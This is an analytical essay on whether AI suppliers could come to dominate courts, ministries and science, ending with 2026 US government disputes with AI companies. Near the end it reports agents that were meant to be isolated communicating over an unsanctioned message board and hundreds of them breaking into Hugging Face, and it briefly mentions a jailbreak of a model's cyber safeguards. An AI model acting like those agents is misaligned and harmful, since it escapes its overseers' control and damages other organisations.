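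Courts are a harder test of the claim that AI adoption is slow, because their mistakes can take away people's freedom. *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that, of 112 federal judges who answered a survey, more than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work and about 22% used one daily or weekly. This is much faster than adoption over decades. Yet the judges say they still make the decisions. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses AI to build timelines and suggest questions for lawyers, and sometimes has it draft a ruling after he has decided the case.

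A judge who decides a case and then lets a model write the reasons still controls the result, but gives AI some influence over precedent. In a common-law system, later courts follow the reasons in a judgment as well as its result. By December, Lessig was writing about the rise of AI-written opinions (*Against AI-Shaming v2*, 2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* attributes the limits on AI's power to institutions and the physical world rather than to the systems themselves, so its argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that a gradual effect doesn't make AI similar to earlier technologies. Her objection matters more here, because slow adoption gives courts and ministries time to prepare but doesn't by itself prevent a barrier from disappearing over 30 years.

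### Whether suppliers could steer the decisions

Chips are still the most concentrated layer of the AI sector, and in early 2026 Nvidia had 83% of the market by value, according to Stead and Hobbs. A chip maker can withhold its chips, but it would find it very hard to make a chip favour one side in a lawsuit. Anyone who wants to influence AI's decisions has to control the model or the product built on it, and institutions have more choice of models and products than of chips.

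US courts already buy AI tools from several companies. Wu reports that the federal judiciary has contracts with Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, while courts in Los Angeles and the Michigan Supreme Court use a start-up called Learned Hand. This makes it hard for one seller to influence every court. But rival products can run on the same developer's model, so a court that wants independent advice has to find out which model each product uses.

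A legal AI must also produce rulings that other courts accept. If a supplier made its model favour the supplier's friends, appeal courts would overturn the rulings and lawyers would complain. This is probably the best argument that the spheres will stay separate. It holds up well for crude bias, as long as the appeal courts reach their own conclusions.

Suppose an appeal court has an 80% chance of noticing a serious error. With two independent appeals, the error survives 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If both courts rely on the same model and it misses the same errors each time, the second appeal catches nothing the first missed, and the error survives 20% of the time.

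Small biases are harder to catch, because many disputes have two defensible outcomes. Imagine 1,000 close cases between companies and their customers, of which companies would normally win half. A model that raises the companies' share to 55% changes 50 results, and each of those rulings may look reasonable. A researcher could find the bias in the totals, but only if she knew what share companies would have won without the model. Chance alone would usually move that share by only about 1.6 percentage points.

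Suppliers also have imperfect control over their own models. Amodei describes training as more like growing something than building it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Ball cites this as evidence that agents can act in ways their operators neither expected nor allowed. Farrell and Shalizi think a model is hard to bias precisely, because nobody fully understands how it simplifies its input. Subordinates can also manipulate a model. Chinese provincial officials learned to inflate their figures when leaders judged them by economic growth, and officials whose superiors rely on AI summaries could similarly write documents to suit the AI. Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy with AI will be harder to control than either critics or enthusiasts expect.

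If they are right, a deliberate seizure of power becomes less likely, but gradual disempowerment doesn't. A model that no one can steer may still move decisions away from legal or scientific standards, leaving nobody to blame or vote out.

Developers can also train a model to refuse unlawful orders, and a well-trained model might do so more reliably than a frightened official. But this gives a great deal of power to whoever writes the restrictions, and a US court has already ruled on restrictions that Anthropic trained into Claude.

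### Resistance, and whether law needs human judges

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks the gradual scenarios leave out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make the danger worse and, according to Jedlička, none that slow it down. People organise, strike and vote, and some reject a technology precisely because they feel forced to accept it. They may also react to what they expect AI to do, long before it does it. The 43 American cities that voted in November 2026 to restrict data centres fit this account well.

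However, most forms of resistance work only while the people resisting are needed. Court clerks, for example, can strike effectively only if courts need clerks. Resistance is therefore likely to achieve the most early on, when people still have leverage but the danger is hard to prove.

A follower of Luhmann would reply differently. Luhmann's spheres consist of communications rather than people, so an AI judgment that applies statutes and cites precedents is still a legal communication. Law might survive the replacement of every judge, as arithmetic survived the replacement of human calculators. This seems right in principle, so replacing people doesn't by itself amount to dominance. But human judges also notice when a colleague stops following the law. If AI took over their work, something independent of whoever controlled the AI would have to do that checking.

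### Data protection as a barrier

German lawyers and social scientists faced a similar problem when governments began to use computers. Pohle (2012), in *Social Networks, Functional Differentiation of Society, and Data Protection*, recalls that some pioneers of data protection, including Adalbert Podlech, Paul J. Müller and Ulrich Dammann, drew on Luhmann and wanted it to keep the spheres apart. Most people instead think of data protection as a way to keep personal matters private.

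A doctor knows someone as a patient, a bank knows the same person as a borrower, and a tax office knows her as a taxpayer. As long as they don't share what they know, the bank can't refuse her a loan because of her illness. Paper files protected people almost by accident, because combining them took so much work. Computers removed that obstacle. The first data protection law, which Hesse passed in 1970, also protected the balance between parliament and government, since officials with computers might know far more than the legislators who were supposed to supervise them.

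Pohle applied the idea to Facebook and Google+. He demanded that social networks not pass on the information they collected about people, least of all to the police or intelligence services. He also wanted governments to regulate them like monopolies, so that they couldn't use what they knew to gain political influence. He called them the worst totalitarian danger to Western societies since the fall of the Soviet Union. That now looks exaggerated, though data protection law may have helped limit the danger.

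An equivalent for AI could start with the same two rules. A supplier that serves both courts and tax offices would have to keep their data apart, and could not use either contract to gain favours elsewhere. But separating data isn't enough, because a model used in both places can have the same bias in each, even if they share no data. Courts would also need control over the model itself. They would have to decide when to adopt a new version, test it on old cases, and keep either a second supplier available or an open-weight model ready on their own computers. They would also need enough staff who could still decide cases without the model.

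Some people in the legal system are working on parts of this. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure site, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test the leading models. A New York state senator has introduced a bill that would forbid judges from citing invented legal authority (Post Journal, *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions*, 2026). National rules are further off. In November 2026, Law360 reported that officials were close to shelving the federal judiciary's main effort, partly because nobody could agree on how to define AI (*Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*).

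### One model for every court and ministry

In a hypothetical country, all courts and ministries use one company's model. A baker deducts the cost of a new oven, and the tax office's model drafts a letter refusing the deduction. She appeals, and the court's copy of the same model drafts the judgment. The company has a monopoly, but we can't tell from that alone whether it has primacy or dominance.

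It is primacy if the judge studies the baker's file before reading the draft and rejects drafts that are wrong, and if the judiciary chooses the version of the model, tests whether it favours the tax office, and could switch suppliers within a year at a bearable cost. The company would still have enormous influence, because it could raise its price and its model would affect how quickly cases moved and which arguments lawyers bothered to make. But the judge would decide the baker's case under tax law.

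The company dominates the court if it can change how the model weighs evidence and judges sign the new drafts without being able to detect the change. It also dominates the court if, facing a ruling against it, it threatens to withdraw the model and the court gives in. If the finance minister orders the company to make the model favour the tax office and the company obeys, politics dominates the court and the company is only its instrument.

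Suppose instead that judges can reject any draft but accept 99% of them. The model may be very good, or the judges may have stopped reading. The acceptance rate alone can't show which, but the judiciary could test this by adding a few drafts with deliberate mistakes and counting how many the judges catch.

The country could also move from primacy to dominance without anyone planning it. After 15 years, few of its judges would have written a judgment unaided, and the rival suppliers might have gone out of business. The courts could still legally cancel the contract, but they would have to close for months if they did. If the company then asked for a say in which cases the model handled, the courts would find it very hard to refuse.

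## What evidence would tell dominance from primacy

If a country's courts and ministries all used one company's AI model, that company would probably be very large, but its size would be poor evidence of who was deciding the cases. Export figures alone are also poor evidence of whether an industry is heavily taxed or helps choose the government. Oil and gas make up more than half of Norway's goods exports, and the state taxes the profits from them at 78%. Bananas were becoming Honduras's main export in 1911, when Samuel Zemurray, an American banana trader, financed an armed expedition that helped return a former president to power. The new government gave his company land and tax concessions.

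Market value doesn't distinguish dominance from primacy either, because investors pay for expected profits whether they come from a good product or from government favor. News coverage has the same problem, since a company gets a lot of it both when it wins a political fight and when a court breaks it up.

### Counting words about each sphere

The sociologist Steffen Roth and his colleagues have made the most ambitious attempt to measure the weight of whole spheres. They count the words in books that belong to each sphere, on the assumption that people write more about what matters more to them. In *Big data insights into social macro trends (1800–2000)*, Roth, Schwede and colleagues (2019) took the 2,000 most frequent words in Google's collection of scanned books in English, French and German, and kept those that clearly refer to only one sphere. For example, they counted "money" towards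 the economy but dropped "university" because it refers to both education and science. For each year, they then added up each sphere's words and divided by the total number of words in that year's books.

Politics came first in all three languages for nearly the whole period. By 2000 science was second and the economy third, so Roth and colleagues doubt that "capitalist" describes modern Western societies well. *Big Data Insights Into Social Macro Trends* (Roth, Mansur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the count for English with a newer version of the collection, a longer list of words and books up to 2018. Politics again led for most of the period, but mentions of both politics and the economy declined after the 2007–08 financial crisis, and science overtook politics around 2010.

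The results depend heavily on which books are in the collection. In the 2019 study, science overtook the economy in English in the 1970s. When the same words are used with the newer collection, the economy keeps second place until around the financial crisis, some 30 years later. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, had already found that scientific texts made up a growing share of earlier versions of the collection over the 20th century. The capitalised "Figure", which is typical of academic articles, overtook the ordinary "figure" in the 1960s.

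In Roth's first study of this kind, the five words that stood for science were "system", "method", "theory", "research" and "analysis". An academic book about banking or elections would use all of them often. At least part of the measured rise of science may therefore reflect a rise in the number of academic books that university libraries gave Google to scan. The collection also holds only one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a monograph with few readers.

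Even with a better collection, counting mentions would not show which institution controls the other. "The court broke up the company" and "the company bought the court" both mention one court and one company. Authors may also write most about politics when they fear that business is taking it over. Roth and colleagues call their work exploratory and point out that the economy can become more important without dominating society. The newer count stops in 2018, before most people had heard of large language models, and has no category for AI. Word counts can track what people pay attention to, but telling primacy from dominance takes evidence about particular decisions.

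### Six tests

The most useful decisions to study are those in which an AI company wanted one result and another sphere's standard pointed to a different one. In *Power*, first published in 1974, the political theorist Steven Lukes (2021) similarly argues that somebody who affects what others do controls them only if the effect is the one he wanted. AI tools affected arXiv, for example, but no AI company chose arXiv's limit on submissions.

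| Test | Favours primacy | Favours dominance | Usable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion: can a lead in AI win a result elsewhere without meeting the standard there? | AI companies win about as often as the merits of their cases predict | They win with arguments or results that would fail from anyone else | Court rulings, scores in public tenders, reviews by people who don't know the names |
| Refusal: when somebody outside the sector says no, whose decision stands? | The refusal stands, or a court or parliament settles the dispute by its usual rules | The company gets its way by threatening or punishing the other side | Rejected bills, cancelled contracts and what had become of them a year later |
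| Direction: how large are the effects each way? | AI companies change others more, but others also change them | Others adapt, and can do almost nothing that makes the companies adapt | Dated product releases, laws and rulings, with the changes that followed |
| Standards: do people still decide for their own sphere's reasons? | Legal or scientific reasons predict the decision | The supplier's interest predicts it better | Judgments, referee reports, minutes and experiments with test cases |
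| Replacement: how fast and at what cost can users change supplier? | Weeks or months, at a bearable cost | Users would have to stop essential work | Outages, contracts and practice runs |
| Failure: who bears the loss if the sector collapses? | Mostly its owners and lenders | Everybody else, who must rescue it on its owners' terms | Debt records, insolvency law and emergency exercises |

The tests of conversion, refusal and standards matter most, because they concern who makes a decision and why. The direction test mainly separates primacy from ordinary influence. If governments affect AI companies as much as the companies affect governments, the companies don't have even primacy. The replacement and failure tests measure how much pressure a supplier could apply. A supplier that nobody can replace may never use its position, so a bad result on either test is a warning that dominance is possible.

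A test of conversion has to allow for honest advantages. An AI company may win more lawsuits because it hires better lawyers, and courts are supposed to reward good legal arguments. The best evidence comes from hiding the company's name from the people judging its work. In 2017 Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin published an experiment at a computer science conference in which two reviewers of each paper saw the authors' names and two did not. Seeing the names roughly doubled the odds of a favourable review for papers from leading companies. A company's reputation could therefore bring it some scientific success that its paper hadn't earned, although this is much less power than choosing what the conference accepted.

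Refusals are easy to misread because the most public disputes may involve the weakest threats. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz distinguished power, which gets people to comply, from force, which somebody uses when they don't. They argued that carrying out a threat is an admission of defeat, since the threat alone wasn't enough. A company that cuts off a ministry has hurt it, but has gained control only if that ministry, or another one that was watching, then gives in.

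To study standards, Leydesdorff (2009), in *Luhmann Reconsidered*, proposes measuring how separate the spheres are with factor analysis, a statistical method that can find groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts. In a court's judgments, "statute" and "precedent" should belong to one group, and "margin" and "customer" to another. If the commercial words gradually joined the group that appears with the court's conclusions, commercial reasons might be replacing legal ones.

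A model can write excellent legal prose for a ruling that somebody wanted for other reasons, so a better test would be to give judges pairs of invented case files. Judges who decide by law should change their ruling when a legally relevant fact changes, and keep it when the only difference is whether the supplier gains.

### When nobody objects

The refusal test works only if somebody refuses. In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, the political scientist Robert Dahl judged influence partly by how often people succeeded in starting or vetoing policies. A citizens' commission started no policies and vetoed none of the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this as evidence that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike.

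A lack of open conflict can also hide weakness. In their later article, Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept. Congress passes them all, so the president looks powerful even though he has adapted to Congress. If an AI company and a government never clash, either may fear the other, or they may agree.

Nelson Polsby, a student of Dahl's, objected that an infinite number of things fail to happen, so researchers can pick whichever ones suit their politics. Lukes answered that researchers who claim to have found hidden power must give a good reason to think that people would otherwise have acted differently, and must identify what stopped them.

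His best example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in two neighbouring Indiana steel cities with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, where several steel companies operated, acted to clean its air in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built, waited until 1962. US Steel seldom intervened. Its executives agreed that the air was terrible but did nothing, and for years the company's reputation was enough to keep the issue out of politics. Crenson also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

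Gary also had a strong party organisation, and East Chicago did not. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects more generally that Bachrach and Baratz confuse covert control with a community-wide bias. A councillor in Gary might have dropped a clean-air bill because a US Steel manager hinted at layoffs, or because everybody in town took it for granted that smoke meant jobs, but US Steel would have acted only in the first case.

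Lukes also discusses cases in which two parties could each have produced the result alone. Suppose a state drops an AI law after an AI company and the federal government both threaten to sue, and either threat would have been enough. The state would have dropped the law without the company's threat, yet the company had the power to stop it. A researcher who studied only that case could easily conclude that the company had no power.

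Hidden power should be easiest to detect when it weakens. Lukes points to how Czechs behaved in 1968, when their government briefly relaxed its control. For AI, the equivalent might be a second supplier entering a country that had only one. If ministries then started drafting liability rules they had avoided for years, fear of the first supplier would plausibly explain why they had waited. Abandoned drafts and internal emails could help confirm it.

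### Outages, events and comparisons

AI companies may prefer countries with capable governments and good universities. If countries with more AI also have different laws, a researcher can't tell from this alone whether AI changed the laws or the laws attracted AI. Outages help with this reverse causation problem because they are sudden and usually unrelated to what users were about to decide.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on it. During eight major outages between February and August 2023, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average, according to SMU, the Singapore university where two of the researchers work. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a newer study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that compares how share prices react to company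 news when ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are working and when they aren't. That comes closer to testing whether markets still perform their own function without AI.

A ban can serve the same purpose. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions that led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked over 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing the block rose. Another analysis of the ban, summarised in *Beyond Code* (2025), found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output, and some improvement among less experienced programmers.

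Programmers may have recovered after the ban because they didn't need ChatGPT or because they soon regained access to it. Only the first explanation would suggest that they weren't dependent on it. The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's release, and an office that had relied on AI for ten years would probably find it much harder to manage without it.

Outages have since become more common, which gives researchers more to study. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports data from Ookla, a company that monitors internet services. Ookla counted the days on which users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot. It found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them for Claude. Some of the increase may come from growth in users, because Ookla compared each day with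 the median for the whole period.

Some users switch during an outage. IBTimes UK's *Claude and Gemini Gain Ground as ChatGPT Stumbles* reports that searches for Claude nearly doubled when ChatGPT failed for over ten hours in June 2025, though it cites only unnamed market intelligence for the increase. But switching works only if the alternative is still running. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had problems for two to three hours, according to ITPro's *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’*. SpaceX said an outage at its Memphis data centre had affected xAI's Grok and other companies that used its computing power, and Anthropic had a contract to rent capacity from SpaceX. The cause of OpenAI's trouble is less clear, though users leaving the other two may have overloaded it.

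Shared infrastructure makes a large difference to the replacement test. If two independent suppliers are each down 1% of the time, they are down together for less than an hour a year. If both depend entirely on one data centre that is down 1% of the time, a customer of both has neither for about 88 hours a year. Other shared services can also be the weak point. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) notes that in November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT among other services.

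Event studies are better suited to the direction test. They compare a share's movement around an announcement with its normal behaviour. If a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, it should rise by 1.5% when the market rises by 1%. If it rises by 4% instead, the extra 2.5 percentage points are its abnormal return. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases of leading models and found that the shares previously most sensitive to AI use outperformed the least sensitive ones around the releases. This measures how investors expect AI companies to affect other firms. A full test would also calculate abnormal returns for AI companies around new laws and court rulings, then compare the two sets of returns.

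The evidence also needs a good comparison group. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined the reaction to news about AI agents on 24 February 2026. Trading in eight companies that service older computer systems was about twice normal, but so was trading in the seven software and infrastructure companies used as controls. The extra trading is therefore weak evidence that the news affected the service companies in particular. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) tries to address a related problem by removing the part of market movements that general nervousness or the mood of the news can explain.

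Comparing countries over time could test for effects on courts. Suppose AI companies' share of victories in court rises from 50% to 60% in a country where all courts adopt one supplier's model, and from 50% to 57% in a similar country where they use several. The single supplier's effect is then about three percentage points, since the share would probably have risen seven points anyway. This assumes the two countries would otherwise have changed alike. If the first country's courts were already weaker, and also accepted a bad contract, we would wrongly attribute the effects of that weakness to the supplier.

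Long delays make any of these designs less reliable. Gary acted 13 years after East Chicago, and a two-year study of either city could easily have missed the difference. The most important events are also rare. If a company could overturn one refusal in five, an observer of 12 refusals would still have about a 7% chance of seeing none overturned (0.8¹²). The whole AI sector has never collapsed, so evidence for the failure test has to come from exercises, such as asking a hospital to work for a week without its AI.

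### An invented country with one AI supplier

Tavia is an imaginary country of five million people. One company, Corvane, supplies all its AI and has sales worth 6% of GDP. Researchers collect five years of evidence.

| Test | What the researchers find | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Corvane won 22 of its 40 lawsuits. Retired judges who read the files without names would have let it win 21. | Primacy |
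| Refusal | Public bodies turned down 12 of Corvane's requests, including one for a tax exemption. It reversed one refusal, through an ordinary planning appeal. | Primacy |
| Direction | Corvane's products led 30 public bodies to reorganise their work. Public decisions led Corvane to change a product or price nine times. | Primacy |
| Standards | In 200 pairs of test files that differed only in whether Corvane would gain, judges changed their ruling four times. They did so about as often when they read the same file twice. | Primacy |
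| Replacement | Changing supplier would take 14 months, and until then the courts could handle only 40% of their cases. | Dominance |
| Failure | Hospitals would have to postpone a third of operations. No law lets the state take over Corvane's servers, so the owners could set the terms of a rescue. | Dominance |

The verdict is primacy because judges and officials in Tavia still make their own decisions and Corvane loses when the rules are against it, not because four results outnumber two. The last two results mean it could do enormous damage if it chose to. Doubling its sales to 12% of GDP wouldn't change the verdict unless it also changed who made the decisions.

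One different outcome in the refusal test would change the verdict to dominance, even if Corvane's record in the 40 lawsuits and the judges' answers to the test files stayed the same. Suppose Corvane responds to the refusal of its tax exemption by announcing that it will switch off the courts' model on Friday, and parliament grants the exemption on Thursday. Corvane has then decided a question of tax policy without persuading the legislators that the exemption is a good idea. It can repeat the threat next month, because the courts still need 14 months to replace the model. Its dominance would extend at least to any decision it cares about enough to make such a threat.

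If the courts had kept an open-weight model ready and could have resumed most of their work within a week, parliament could have let Friday pass without granting the exemption. The case would be harder for the researchers if parliament had expected the threat and granted the exemption as soon as Corvane asked. They would have no refusal to record, and their best evidence might be a tax bill that a minister drafted and quietly dropped.

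## The US government's disputes with AI companies in 2026

American authorities had four public disputes with the leading AI developers in 2026, over who may use a model, what the armed forces may do with one, which research a company should pause, and who is responsible when AI agents break into another company's systems. These disputes are the best real cases so far for applying the tests of refusal, direction and replacement.

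### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was available to anyone and had safeguards against most cybersecurity work. Mythos was available to a much smaller group of customers, for whom Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

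The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a rule for goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes his use of each as new. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, or treated access to one as an export.

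Officials seem to have acted because they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Mondaq cites public reporting that another US company had brought the problem to senior officials. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a specific piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could find. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a new one. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, and the administration did not publicly explain its view at the time, so outsiders could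 not judge who was right.

On 26 June Lutnick let selected US organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos again, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had made security commitments, and access began to return on 1 July. Lutnick said his staff had worked with the company for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

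On 26 June, OpenAI limited a release at the government's request, without being ordered to. It gave its next models first to a small group of partners, after telling officials who was taking part, and called this a short-term step towards a wider release. An executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation, but OpenAI had good reason to cooperate because a competitor had just lost its best product overnight.

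The order shows how fast the government can act, but it is a weak test of how much anyone depended on the models. The models were three days old, so few customers could have rebuilt their work around them, and Anthropic's other models kept running. Officials might hesitate much longer before switching off a model that hospitals had used for years.

### What the Pentagon wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could kill without a human decision. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

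That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that a general planning a lawful operation shouldn't have to ask a software supplier for permission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that such an arrangement creates uncertainty, because the armed forces can't plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over some lawful uses. Anthropic's lawyer answered in court that a government can choose not to buy a product it dislikes, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk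 Label* (2026).

On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either label the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the label treats a company as a danger to national security while the Act treats it as essential.

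Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two statutes.

### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, and a difference of a few words between the statutes mattered a great deal.

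| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court and date | Federal district court, San Francisco, 27 August | Federal appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
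| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Section 3252 is about hidden sabotage, and that a company that openly insists on its contract terms isn't a saboteur. The Pentagon's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the regulations assign the risk assessment to somebody else. Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once it is running on military systems, and the government eventually stopped relying on Michael's warning that the company could disable Claude in the middle of an operation.

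Lin concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by seeking to make a public example of it, and had given it no chance to respond first. But she rejected the company's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and confirmed that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. He held that the company's motive didn't matter under Section 4713. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, a software company that can cut off customers for not paying might also count as a risk under this reading. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson similarly warned that the majority's reading would let the government label as a risk any contractor whose lawful terms it disliked. She read "otherwise manipulate"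 as covering only hostile or deceptive acts because the phrase follows words like "sabotage".

The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the Pentagon's continued efforts to make a deal. The Washington majority took these efforts as a sign that officials had not minded Anthropic's public advocacy. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close", and she thought officials who feared sabotage would have been unlikely to send such an email.

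The judges disagreed sharply, but they may still have been deciding by law. Both courts argued about what the statutes meant, and neither treated Anthropic's commercial importance or the Pentagon's wishes as settling the case. The war did influence the Washington court, though. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing one company's financial losses against the prospect of judges managing military supplies during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

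On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company argued the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

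Until then, both rulings apply. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts under Section 4713, but Lin's injunction stops it from using Section 3252 or enforcing the wider boycott, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

### How hard Claude was to replace

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, but removing Claude took much longer. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, and its final deadline was 30 September. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after the ban. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays CNBC reporting that American forces used Claude to support their operations there. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses.

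The government could change its supplier of ordinary AI in about seven months, even during a war, so the supplier had limited power over it. But it found Anthropic's Mythos, the most capable model, harder to do without, even though officials had called the company a danger. In April, while the lawsuits were under way, Anthropic offered government agencies an early version for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. White House officials discussed working together on it, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. In May even Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the government as a whole was handling.

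Anthropic had little need for the Pentagon's $200 million. At its August 2026 rate, it took in that much revenue in little more than a day. But it told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, because Hegseth had told all military contractors not to do business with it and over a hundred business customers had asked what the dispute meant for them. The government's leverage came mostly from its authority over other buyers. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute had allowed Hegseth to order the boycott.

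### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, wanted a small team working with it to handle any further research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

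Anthropic and OpenAI replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to prevent people from using their models to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

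The refusal test is hard to apply here. The companies may have refused the agency's request, or they may have privately agreed to part of it, since restricting access partly meets the request. The agency made a request rather than issuing an order, so there will be no court record of who gave in.

The request also affects science. Cryptographers normally publish the attacks they find, so that others can replace weak codes before criminals discover the same flaws. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If a small team and a security agency decided what other cryptographers could learn, publication in part of the field would depend on national security instead of the usual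 scientific reasons. This would be true whether the agency or the companies had more power.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The independent evaluator METR had investigated the attack and found, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

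OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California argues that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability is an old idea in liability law and often decides whether someone has to pay for harm they didn't intend. If the court accepts California's argument, it will judge an AI company by a standard it could also apply to a chemical plant or a railway.

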